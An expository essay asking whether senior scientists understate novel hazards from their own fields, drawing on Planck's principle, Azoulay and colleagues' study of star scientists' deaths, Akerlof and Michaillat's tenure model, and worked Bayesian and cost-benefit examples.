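# Do Senior Scientists Discount New Risks From Their Own Field?

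## What the question asks

Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, is the claim that a new scientific idea gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds. People often add a second claim, that established scientists also play down new dangers in their own work. If true, this would be a reason to trust the younger side when a field argues about the hazards of what it is making. Whether it is true is a separate question from whether Planck was right.

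### Planck's remark

The famous wording comes from Planck's *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*. A new scientific truth, Planck wrote, "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because "its opponents eventually die" and people who have known it all along take their place. The standard English translation turns the tendency Planck described into something like a law. In the German, which Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints beside the translation, the verb is *pflegt*, roughly "tends to", and the opponents die out *allmählich*, gradually. A more literal rendering in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) keeps the hedge: a new truth "usually does not gain general acceptance" by converting its opponents.

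Planck had made the point more mildly fifteen years earlier, in a lecture to an association of engineers in Berlin. The German text in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949) dates it to 17 February 1933. In the English version, in *The New Science*, Planck says that an innovation rarely makes its way by converting its opponents, and that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", referring to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle. Planck concluded that if the young carry ideas forward, it matters a great deal how schools teach them to think. The popular version is shorter and harsher than either of Planck's. In the mailing-list post *Adage*, Garson O'Toole (2017) found that the economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1975 that science progresses "funeral by funeral", and credited Planck.

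In the autobiography, the remark closes the story of a quarrel over heat, though people often take it to be about quantum theory, which came later. Planck held that nobody can completely reverse the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one, so it differs in kind from a weight sinking to a lower height. The energeticists, a rival school, held that the two were perfectly analogous. Planck's arguments had no effect against what he called the "authority" of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

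The story doesn't fit the principle well. By Planck's own account, the field was persuaded, though not by his arguments. It changed its mind when Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory explained why heat flows one way, and in the 1933 lecture Planck credited experiments with the theory's rapid success at the end of the century. Planck also changed his own mind. He admitted that he had been indifferent and even hostile to the atomic theory at the time of the quarrel, but he later based his radiation law of 1900 on Boltzmann's way of connecting entropy with probability.

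### From theories to hazards

Planck's opponents were judging a theory. Nobody in the quarrel over heat was asking whether the work might hurt someone.

A judgment about a hazard is an estimate of the probability of an event that may never happen. A scientist who fully accepts the relevant theory can still put that probability at one in ten or one in ten thousand. A scientist who calls a hazard serious is also asking colleagues to slow down, spend money or stop. Someone could easily be open to new theories but dismissive of new warnings, or the reverse.

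The two habits can even work against each other. A toxicologist who learned early on that a compound does harm at any dose might refuse to accept good evidence of a safe threshold. That is the stubbornness Planck had in mind, and it leads to too much worry. An engineer who doubts that a new technique will ever work will probably also give a low estimate of its danger, since a technique that fails can do little damage. But that estimate has nothing to do with defending the technique. A colleague who has staked a career on it may believe more firmly in its power and fear it more for that reason.

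Tests of Planck's principle have disagreed on whether older scientists are slow to accept theories. Even a solid finding that they are would leave the question about hazards open, because answering it requires evidence from scientists judging dangers.

### What "senior" can mean

The word "senior" can mean at least four things: age, years in the field, eminence, or a current stake, such as a laboratory, company or research programme that stands to lose from an adverse judgment. Writers on the subject shift between these meanings. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn sets Planck's sentence next to a passage by Darwin, who did not expect to convince "experienced naturalists" who had spent years looking at the facts from the opposite point of view. Darwin's complaint is about years in the field, while Planck's is about eminence. Kuhn himself describes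 the people who start revolutions as "so young or so new" to their field that practice has not yet tied them to its rules.

Age and time in a field are different things, since a physicist who moves into biology at fifty is old but new to the field. People who study scientific careers seldom have birth dates, so many of them use the years since a scientist's first publication as a stand-in for age. Kwiek and Roszka (2021), in *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers*, tested this substitution for 20,569 Polish academics, whose real ages were in a national register. The correlation between the two measures was 0.90 in immunology and microbiology, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.35 in the arts and humanities. Polish scholars in the arts and humanities had started publishing in international journals late, so their first recorded publication came long after their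 careers began.

In artificial intelligence, by contrast, researchers can be both young and experienced. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. By that standard, a 32-year-old with seven years of experience is senior.

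Long service does not guarantee eminence either. Planck had been writing about entropy since his 1879 dissertation and became a full professor in Berlin in 1892, but by his own account he still could not get a hearing against better-known men.

Scientists of any age or reputation can have a present stake. An emeritus professor with great standing may have no laboratory left to defend, while the founder of a two-year-old company may have a lot to lose despite having no standing. Institutions have stakes too. In 1887 the philosophical faculty at Göttingen gave an essay by Max Planck second prize in a competition and awarded no first prize. Its verdict objected to Planck's remarks on a law proposed by Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's own professor of physics. Planck had sided with Weber's opponent, Hermann von Helmholtz, and thought this was the main reason for the decision. Planck was not a neutral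 witness, but if he was right, the jurors were defending their own institution, whatever their age.

Surveys often use something easier to ask about, such as a job title. In the questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, the "seniority" variable records the respondent's current position, from undergraduate student to professor and emeritus professor. Rank combines all four meanings. A full professor is probably older than a doctoral student, has spent longer in the field, is better known and is more likely to run a laboratory, so a difference between the two ranks doesn't show which of these caused it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a paper on the rise of deep learning, emphasizes the position and influence of incumbents more than age alone. If that is correct, waiting for people to retire is a poor way to close a gap between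 ranks, because their successors will have the same interest.

### When a low estimate is a mistake

A novel risk is a possible harm from a line of research that has no accident record yet, so anyone estimating its probability has to rely on argument and indirect evidence. An own-field judgment is a scientist's assessment of a hazard from their own line of work. To discount a risk is to give it a lower probability or a lower priority than the available evidence supports. A researcher can get one right and the other wrong, for example by accepting that a disaster has a one-in-twenty chance but still putting off every precaution.

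Senior scientists discount a risk only if their estimate is lower than it should be. Judging that requires some standard for the right estimate, which for new risks tends to become available late or never. Suppose the senior people in a field put the chance of a serious accident over the next twenty years at 1 per cent, and the junior people put it at 10 per cent. The gap does not show who is wrong. The seniors may be complacent, the juniors may be alarmist, or both may be wrong.

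Waiting is of limited help in deciding between the two estimates. The senior estimate gave twenty years without an accident a probability of 0.99 and the junior estimate gave it 0.90, so that outcome would favour the seniors by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Favouring them by a factor of ten would take about two dozen comparable, independent hazards, all passing without incident (1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 9.8), and few fields have that many. An accident would favour the juniors by a factor of ten (0.10/0.01), but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Precautions also make the record harder to interpret. If the warnings lead a laboratory to install better containment and nothing then escapes, both sides can cite this as support.

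In the meantime, we can judge a scientist's estimate only by weaker standards: whether it changes when new evidence comes in, whether it stays the same when someone rephrases the question, and whether the scientist knows the things it depends on. Knowledge of the field covers only some of those things. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape the outcome. Still, the respondents know how the systems work, which most people who worry about them don't.

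Stubbornness does not prove bad faith. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014) attributes to Kuhn the idea that established scientists have an incentive to resist new theories because accepting them would mean throwing away their life's work. Kuhn's own account is kinder. He thought that lifelong resistance broke no scientific standard and came from confidence that the old framework would eventually solve its remaining problems. The same confidence keeps ordinary research going, and he added that most scientists can be won over in one way or another. Some of this applies to hazards, since past experience may give a researcher good reason to expect the field's usual methods to cope with a new problem. But a scientist can wrongly resist a theory for thirty years with little harm to anyone else, whereas delay in recognizing a hazard may hurt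 other people.

### Why senior and junior estimates might differ

If senior and junior researchers do give different estimates, the gap could have several causes. An experience effect is a change in a person's views that comes from more years in the field. The change may not be an improvement, because familiarity can teach people what is safe but can also make them less alert to danger. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people that comes from when they trained. Kwiek and Roszka, reviewing research on scientific productivity, describe how competition for jobs and the supply of funding at the start of a career can affect a whole generation for decades. A period effect is a change in everyone's views at one time, after an event such as an accident or a startling new product. A single survey can't separate experience effects from cohort effects, because everyone with thirty years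 in the field also trained thirty years ago.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined, stayed or answered, rather than from people changing their minds. For example, worried researchers may leave a field early, so that those who remain at sixty never worried much. Surveys add another selection effect, because only some people respond. Grace and colleagues had replies from 15 per cent of the researchers they reached, and they kept the invitation vague so that opinions on the subject would not affect who took part.

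Three explanations draw on these processes. According to the incumbency explanation, senior people protect their position. The reputation, skills, funding or authority they have invested in the existing way of working biases their judgment, an effect called incumbency bias. If so, the gap should be larger for people who have more at stake now, and people who give up their stake should start to sound more like everyone else.

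The expertise explanation is that senior scientists give lower risk estimates because they have seen how the safeguards work and how earlier alarms turned out. If so, their estimates would be closer to the truth, and their junior colleagues would lower their own as they learned more.

Cohort and selection could explain why senior and junior scientists disagree. Senior scientists trained when people had different worries, and different kinds of people entered and stayed in the field. The two groups could therefore disagree even if nobody was protecting their own interests or had learned from experience.

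There may also be no general gap between senior and junior researchers. They might differ in one field and agree in another, or differ in opposite directions over different hazards, and older scientists' reputation for complacency might rest on a few well-remembered cases. Planck's own response to new theories also varied. As an established professor in Berlin, he was among the first to champion Einstein's relativity, but he thought Einstein went too far in proposing particles of light.

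## The case that established scientists protect their position

Planck blamed the prestige of three opponents when an argument about heat failed to persuade them. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber made such complaints a research topic. In the *Science* article *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, Barber noted that scholars had studied how religion and ideology obstruct science but had paid little attention to how scientists do. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004), in the message *resistance to scientific discovery*, counted 173 citations to the article and traced interest in the subject back to at least 1961.

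Barber sorted the causes of resistance into cultural and social ones. The cultural causes are the theories scientists already hold, their convictions about proper method and sometimes their religion. One social cause is that scientists judge a discovery by who made it. Carl von Nägeli, a leading botanist in Munich, gave little weight to the pea experiments that an obscure monk, Gregor Mendel, described to him in letters. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper that had lost its author's name, then found merits in it on learning that the author was the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh. Barber also listed rivalry between schools, distrust of outsiders and older scientists' resistance to younger ones. But he did not think scientists were more closed-minded than other people, and he thought some resistance was unavoidable.

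The Rayleigh story is about deference. The incumbency explanation applies only when judges would lose something if a paper were right, and as far as anyone knows, the committee had nothing to lose.

### What established scientists stand to lose

Established scientists have reputations to protect. Those who are known for a theory lose standing if it fails, and they may lose more if their work turns out to be dangerous rather than just wrong. A chemist whose celebrated compound poisons people may have to take some of the blame, whereas a physicist who backed the wrong theory of heat was only mistaken.

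Scientists may also protect their skills. Martin (1978) argued in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour* that the usual explanations of how scientists respond to unorthodox ideas left out their links to outside interests and their vested interest in their own expertise. Twenty years spent mastering a technique are useful only while people go on using it. A better technique can make that expertise obsolete, and so can a finding that the old one is too dangerous. Outside interests matter more directly for hazards, since a company or ministry that funds a line of research may not want to hear that it does harm.

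Established scientists also help decide who gets grants, who gets hired and what journals publish. They can have reasons to resist something new even when it doesn't threaten their theories. *Strategies for Dissenting Scientists* gives a military example in which commanders resisted accurate naval gunnery and the machine gun for decades because these upset the normal organization of their forces. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* reviews research in which academics rely more on an author's status when they are unsure of the work, as they often are at the frontier of a field. A famous scientist's opinion may therefore carry a lot of weight on a novel risk.

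Career incentives may protect established scientists' position even if they do nothing. In *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, Campanario and Martin contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who dispute accepted physics, and observed that most of these scientists' colleagues have little career incentive to look at unconventional ideas. A doctoral student who suspects that a supervisor's method is unsafe can work out how saying so would probably harm their career, even if no one threatens them.

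Scientists can discount risks without being dishonest. A toxicologist might carefully repeat every experiment in which a favourite compound did harm, but seldom repeat the ones in which it looked safe. Over the years they would throw out many false alarms and very few false reassurances, and would sincerely come to believe that the compound is safe.

It is much harder to show that such motives matter than to think them up. Leading scientists tend to be well informed and right about many things, so a field that follows them may just be following the evidence. To separate their influence from their merits, someone would have to remove them from their fields more or less at random and see what happened.

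### An experiment that death provides

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the relevant workforce. Scientists qualified through unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of a national academy, or great early promise, such as winning a prize. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and 85 per cent were under 70. About half died after a long illness and 41 per cent died suddenly.

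Azoulay and colleagues then identified each dead scientist's subfields without relying on anyone's opinion. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is normally listed as the last author. For every article on which the star was last author in the five years before death, they ran the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. The function measures how similar two articles are from the words in their titles and abstracts and from keywords assigned by professional indexers. It doesn't use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, had twelve such articles, and the function found 72 articles related to one of them. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total, most of which were small and hardly overlapped.

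To find comparison subfields, Azoulay and colleagues took each of the star's articles and looked in the same journal and year for articles whose last author was another elite scientist, still living and within five years of the star's age. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations. For a 1998 article by Herskowitz in *Science*, one match was an article on hepatitis C whose last author earned a doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The articles related to these matches made up 31,142 control subfields. Before the deaths, output in the two groups had followed similar paths.

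The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose that scientists who had never worked with the star published 100 articles in a subfield in the years before the death and 87 in an equal period afterwards. In a matched subfield whose star survived, the count fell from 100 to 80. Subfields go out of fashion anyway, and the first would presumably also have fallen to 80 if its star had lived. The method therefore attributes seven extra articles to the death, an increase of 8.75 per cent (87/80 − 1). This result depends on the assumption that the two subfields would otherwise have changed in parallel. The similar paths before the deaths support that assumption, although they can't prove it.

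Those invented figures resemble the real ones. In the raw averages, output peaked about two years before the death and then fell in both groups, but non-collaborators' output fell less steeply in subfields where a star had died. The "surge" that Azoulay and colleagues describe is therefore relative to the control subfields. Their full estimates also adjust for the calendar year and for each subfield's age and usual level of activity.

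After a star's death, articles by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the controls. Articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, which is also the figure in the working paper of the same title (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015). Former co-authors had written only about 11 of every 100 articles, so they would write about two fewer per 100 and the others nearly eight more, a net gain of about 5 per cent. The direct estimate for all authors together is similar, at 5.2 per cent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. The fall and the rise both grew over time.

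### Who came in

Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra articles came from established scientists in other subfields who had published little or nothing in the star's area before, rather than from the younger generation that Planck's principle would suggest. Rivals already active in the area accounted for little of the growth.

Their articles also did unusually well. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each article by its long-run citations among all articles of the same year, using a pool of more than 17 million, and estimated the effect of a death separately for each rank. Converted from their coefficients into percentages, the changes in articles by non-collaborators look like this:

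| Citation rank among articles of the same year | Change after a star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1 per cent | +37.7% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The only clear growth is in articles that other scientists later cited heavily.

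The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different material. The growth came almost entirely from articles that cited nothing else in the subfield, and it was stronger among articles that did not cite the star. The newcomers also cited more recent work. Yet they seldom overturned anything. Azoulay and colleagues applied a measure of disruption, based on whether later articles cite a new work alongside its predecessors or instead of them, and concluded that the new ideas arrived without displacing the old ones. If the stars had been keeping out ideas that would have refuted them, one would expect more refutations once they were gone.

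### What had kept them out

Azoulay and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the stars had used their power over money and publication. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH panel that reviews grant applications, and another three had edited journals. So few people could not have produced the result, and leaving them out hardly altered it. However, the test covers only formal positions. Journals usually keep their referees anonymous, so the data would not show whether a star had written damning reports on outsiders' manuscripts.

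Deterrence fits the pattern better. When Azoulay and colleagues split the stars at the median number of citations, outsiders' articles rose by 13.3 per cent after the death of a more cited star and by 3.7 per cent after the death of a less cited one. When they split the stars by grant money, the rises were 17.6 per cent for the better funded and 1.4 per cent for the rest. Apparently outsiders had chosen not to work in subfields with a very prominent scientist. Azoulay and colleagues inferred this motive from where the effect was largest, without asking the outsiders, and they stress that these splits show correlations, not causes.

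After a star scientist died, some subfields were harder for outsiders to enter than others. Among the subfields of the more cited stars, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders' articles rose by 6.6 per cent where scientists mostly published with one another, against 13.8 per cent in more loosely connected subfields. Two other measures, based on the similarity between a subfield's articles and the citations among them, showed differences in the same direction, but these comparisons were not statistically significant.

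A star's surviving co-authors seem to have affected entry by outsiders too. Outsiders' articles rose by 14.3 per cent where relatively few of these co-authors had recently sat on NIH review panels, but showed no rise distinguishable from zero where more had. Entry was also weaker where co-authors had written more journal editorials, a rough sign that they held editorial posts, and where they had received more of the subfield's NIH funding. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is the closest the study comes to showing incumbents protecting their position.

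### How a false theory can outlast its defenders

If a star's allies keep choosing who enters a field, the field could keep a bad idea through any number of retirements. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) works out when that would happen. The idea came from flour beetles. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), the working paper that first set out the argument, describes experiments at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s. Entomologists put two species in a jar of flour and expected the fitter one to win. One species always died out, but sometimes it was the fitter one. Beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

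The model replaces egg-eating with tenure decisions. A field has two theories, and nobody knows which is better. Each tenured scientist holds one of them for life and trains students who hold the same one. A randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether each student gets tenure. Unbiased evaluators would reject a supporter of the better theory with probability α and give tenure to a supporter of the worse theory with probability β. Supporters of the better theory do better research on average, so they would be more likely to get tenure (1 − α > β). Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β, the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a supporter of the worse theory, the "power" of the science, by analogy with a statistical test.

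Then they add a bias, ε, which makes evaluators on both sides equally inclined to favour candidates who agree with them. A supporter of the better theory is denied tenure with probability (1 − ε)α by an evaluator on the same side and (1 + ε)α by one on the other side. A supporter of the worse theory gets tenure with probability (1 + ε)β from an evaluator on the same side and (1 − ε)β from one on the other side.

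Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the better theory. Averaged over evaluators, both α and β grow or shrink by the factor 1 + ε(1 − 2σ). The better theory gains ground only when its supporters have the higher chance of tenure, which means when

(α + β) × [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)] < 1.

If σ is close to zero, the factor in square brackets is close to 1 + ε. So when (α + β)(1 + ε) is 1 or less, the better theory wins from any starting point. When it is more than 1, the worse theory can win. Akerlof and Michaillat state the same condition as power falling below α + ε/(1 + ε). Low power is not enough by itself, however. The better theory must also start out with a share of tenured scientists below

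σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)].

Suppose unbiased evaluators would turn down 40 per cent of candidates who hold the better theory and 50 per cent of those who hold the worse one, and the bias is 0.2. Then (0.4 + 0.5) × 1.2 is 1.08, which exceeds 1, and σ* is about 22 per cent. If only a tenth of the tenured scientists hold the better theory, its young supporters get tenure 53.6 per cent of the time and their rivals 58 per cent. The better theory's share then shrinks towards zero, even though its supporters do better research. If better evidence raises the rejection rate for the worse theory's candidates from 50 to 60 per cent, the product falls to 0.96, and the better theory wins however few people held it at first.

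Retirement doesn't appear in any of these conditions because Akerlof and Michaillat assume the same retirement rate for both camps, and it cancels out. In their model, scientists' deaths don't help the truth prevail as long as their colleagues choose their replacements. A field escapes a false belief when its evidence improves or, as in Azoulay and colleagues' data, when people come in from outside, which the model doesn't allow.

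The bias towards people from one's own school of thought is well documented. *Beetles* cites studies of peer review and the sociologist Michèle Lamont's research on academic evaluation, which found this bias. Other assumptions in the model are harsher than real life. No tenured scientist in the model ever changes sides, whereas Planck did, and Kuhn thought most scientists can be won over. If scientists changed sides on the evidence, a false theory would be less likely to survive. But Akerlof and Michaillat found that a false theory could survive even if committees made the decisions, if supporters of the better theory had the stronger bias, or if those supporters trained more students.

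The model also leaves out reputation and skill, and its scientists have nothing to lose. Their only bias is a mild preference for people who agree with them. The model shows that when evidence is weak, this bias can make a field behave as if its members were protecting their interests, but it can't show that scientists do so.

### Whether any of this applies to hazards

Two of the historical cases that Akerlof and Michaillat use to illustrate the model involve harm to patients. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that deaths were 76 per cent more frequent among pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness than among those bled later. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett reported that none of 105 pneumonia patients treated without bloodletting in Edinburgh had died, whereas more than a third of such patients had died when bleeding was routine. Yet William Osler's leading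 textbook recommended local bloodletting for robust patients in 1909 and still did in 1942. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than much smaller operations. Seven years later it still made up 86 per cent of surgical treatments for the disease in the United States. A randomized trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981, after fierce opposition from leading cancer surgeons.

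These were experienced people playing down harm from their own work, and patients suffered as a result. Unlike a novel risk, this harm was already happening and physicians could count it, but the profession ignored the evidence. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute this mainly to professional norms. Physicians believed their duty was to treat each patient from their own experience, not from statistics about strangers, and senior surgeons promoted juniors who could perform the standard operation well. Money and reputation may have played a part too, but these cases don't show how much was due to them rather than to sincere professional belief.

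Evidence about a novel risk is scarce, so the subject would fall among the cases where the model allows errors to last. But the model does not predict which errors. If most senior people in a field share a view of a danger, they will tend to promote people who agree, and the view may survive even if it understates or exaggerates the danger. Akerlof and Michaillat give a reason to distrust consensus in fields with weak evidence, including a consensus that a risk is serious.

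The study of star scientists who died bears less directly on the question. It counts articles, grants and citations, and nobody knows what the 452 scientists would have thought of the ideas that arrived after their deaths, or of any danger. Outsiders who stayed out of a subfield made that choice themselves, and even if a star's presence deterred them, the star might have welcomed them. Citations also measure how much notice other scientists took of an article, not whether it was right.

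Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to other fields. Their data come from academic biomedicine in a period when its basic framework was settled, so they observed ordinary research and not scientific revolutions. They note that earlier tests had found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They expect insiders to control who succeeds leading scientists where research needs costly shared equipment, and they think change may come more easily where people work alone. They leave open whether industrial research works the same way. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Azoulay went a little further, suggesting from anecdotes that the findings might extend to other sciences with low equipment costs.

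The published article also leaves open whether the stars did any damage, describing the effect on social welfare as ambiguous. The abstract of the 2015 working paper ended with the claim that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published abstract drops that sentence. The entrants did not publish more in total. They moved to the star's subfield and wrote less elsewhere, so other fields may have lost what that subfield gained. Some gatekeeping may also help a young field build on shared methods.

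Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain among those who died at an advanced age. This suggests that a dominant current position matters rather than age itself, as the incumbency explanation predicts. The findings therefore provide little evidence about elderly scientists whose influence has already faded.

It is hard to guess whether star scientists deter warnings in the way they deter new theories. The people most likely to notice a hazard early are often insiders, such as students and technicians, who have more to fear than outsiders because they depend on the person whose work they would be criticizing. But an outsider can take a warning to a regulator or a newspaper without winning a grant in the star's field or publishing in its journals. A star may even profit from an alarm, since governments pay for research into dangers.

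A researcher could test this directly by adapting Azoulay and colleagues' design. PubMed's indexers already label articles that deal with adverse effects, so the researcher could check whether reports of harm become more common in a subfield after its star dies, compared with matched subfields. The researcher could also compare stars who held patents on the treatments in question with those who did not. If incumbency explains why harms go unreported, the increase should be larger after the deaths of patent holders. However, such reports are rare. Even when Azoulay and colleagues counted articles of every kind, nearly a third of their yearly counts for individual subfields were zero, so 452 deaths might be too few to reveal a modest change.

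A rise in warnings would still not show that the star had discounted a risk, so someone would have to follow the new warnings for years and count how many proved right. If they proved right about as often as warnings in the matched subfields, the star's presence had probably been keeping valid warnings out. If most proved wrong, the star may have been better at recognizing false alarms.

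## The case that senior scepticism is earned

The chemist Michael Polanyi defended established scientists, though he had good reason to complain about them. During the First World War he proposed a theory of adsorption, the collection of gas molecules on a solid surface. He thought the surface attracts gas across a distance, as a planet holds its atmosphere, so that layers can pile up. The chemist Irving Langmuir thought the forces reached no further than a single layer of molecules. When Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber objected that it ignored what physicists had learned about the electrical structure of matter, and most chemists sided with Langmuir. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that forces of the kind Polanyi needed do exist, but the theory remained out of favour for many years.

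Polanyi told this story in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, published in *Science* in 1963, and concluded that nobody could have avoided the mistake. He argued that researchers can work together only if they share a view of how nature behaves. Laboratories keep getting results that contradict that view, mostly because of an impure sample, a faulty instrument or something else of no importance. A field that took every anomaly seriously could not work, so scientists have to set aside some contrary evidence in the hope that it will prove wrong, and journals have to turn away papers that look absurd. Polanyi accepted that this would sometimes mean rejecting a true theory.

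In Polanyi's case, scepticism slowed progress in surface chemistry and did some damage to his reputation. Wrongly dismissing a sign of danger can do more harm, but the practical problem is the same, because a laboratory that stopped work at every warning would get nothing done.

### How fast scientists change their minds

Mercier is more optimistic than Polanyi. He argues that Planck was wrong, because scientists adopt new theories quickly once the evidence for them is good. Sixteenth-century scholars had sound reasons to reject Copernicus's model, which fitted the data little better than its rivals and could not explain why nobody feels the Earth move. Support grew quickly once Kepler and Galileo had dealt with such problems. Newton's first short article on light persuaded many readers even though he had little authority at the time. Most chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within years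 of its completion. Joseph Priestley, often cited as an example of stubbornness, believed in phlogiston until he died, but Mercier calls him an exception. Plate tectonics went from speculation to textbooks in about a dozen years.

All of these theories won. Anyone who looks only at winning theories will find that good arguments succeed, and will miss any good theory that scientists neglected until it was forgotten. Polanyi's theory is an awkward case for Mercier because chemists went on neglecting it after London had answered the main objection. The operations and bloodletting that Akerlof and Michaillat describe are also awkward for him, because doctors continued them for decades despite the figures against them.

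Mercier concedes that some sciences reach agreement more slowly because their data are less precise. If scientists respond to the quality of the evidence, they should be slow to accept a warning about a new risk when it rests on argument alone, and their slowness would not show that they are protecting anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a toxicologist has seen 48 alarms about compounds, all false. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next alarm is true by dividing the number of true alarms plus one by the total number of alarms plus two. For the toxicologist this gives (0 + 1)/(48 + 2), or 2 per cent. For a junior colleague who has seen only three alarms, all false, it gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent, so their estimates differ even though neither of them is biased.

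Then a study suggests that a new compound is harmful. Assume that such a study would appear 80 per cent of the time if the compound were harmful and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the toxicologist a new estimate of

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14 per cent.

The colleague's new estimate is 0.16/0.24, or about 67 per cent. They have read the same study and reasoned in the same way, but one now thinks the compound is probably safe and the other thinks it is probably harmful. Further independent studies of the same quality would bring them together:

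| Studies suggesting harm | Toxicologist (48 false alarms) | Junior colleague (3 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| One | 14% | 67% |
| Two | 57% | 94% |
| Three | 91% | 99% |

An honest, experienced scientist can be much less worried than a junior one and still change their mind when the evidence is good. Without further studies, the difference in their level of worry will remain.

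The toxicologist's advantage here is knowing a list of 48 cases. The colleague could read the list in an afternoon and would then have no reason to start at 20 per cent. If experience helps only by supplying a record of past alarms, anyone who knows the record can do as well as someone who lived through it.

The record is also useful only if the new alarm resembles the old ones. Forty-eight false alarms about food dyes are little guide to a new kind of pesticide. For hazards that could kill everyone, the record is biased as well as thin, because nobody would be left to record a true alarm. Anyone who looks back will find that every such alarm was false, however large the danger was.

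### When a small probability is enough

A scientist can think an alarm is probably false and still have good reason to act on it. Suppose a £10 million precaution would certainly prevent a harm that would cost £50 million. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of harm is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. After one study, the toxicologist's expected loss is 14 per cent of £50 million, about £7 million, so the toxicologist would wait. The colleague's is about £33 million, so the colleague would act.

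If the harm would cost £100 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000, and both of them should pay for the precaution. The toxicologist should have paid before the study appeared, when a 2 per cent chance already meant an expected loss of £2 billion. The case for acting early is stronger if the harm is irreversible, because a scientist who waits for a second study may be too late to prevent it.

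This argument is also limited, because at a probability of 1 in 100,000 the expected loss is £1 million and the precaution is no longer worth its cost. If describing a large enough disaster could justify a precaution by itself, a field would face Polanyi's problem again, with warnings in place of anomalies. Someone still has to judge whether a probability is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and a count of past alarms can't settle that when few of them resemble the new one. The expertise explanation therefore holds only if senior scientists are good at judging how likely rare events are, as well as familiar with their history.

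### When experience produces good judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus in the wider field that expertise in judgment develops only under conditions researchers can specify.

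Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, because the infections had signs the nurses could learn and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced political experts forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

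The same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at the next, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals find it hard to tell where their skill ends, and they can't judge it by how confident they feel. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century physician was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but was spreading the disease by feeling each patient's tongue without washing hands in between.

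Novel risks meet neither condition. A virologist learns within days whether a culture has grown, but may never learn whether a line of research had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic. Each year without an epidemic feels like confirmation that the work is safe, but it is only weak evidence. Decades of success in the lab also build confidence that can easily spread to questions the virologist has had no practice answering.

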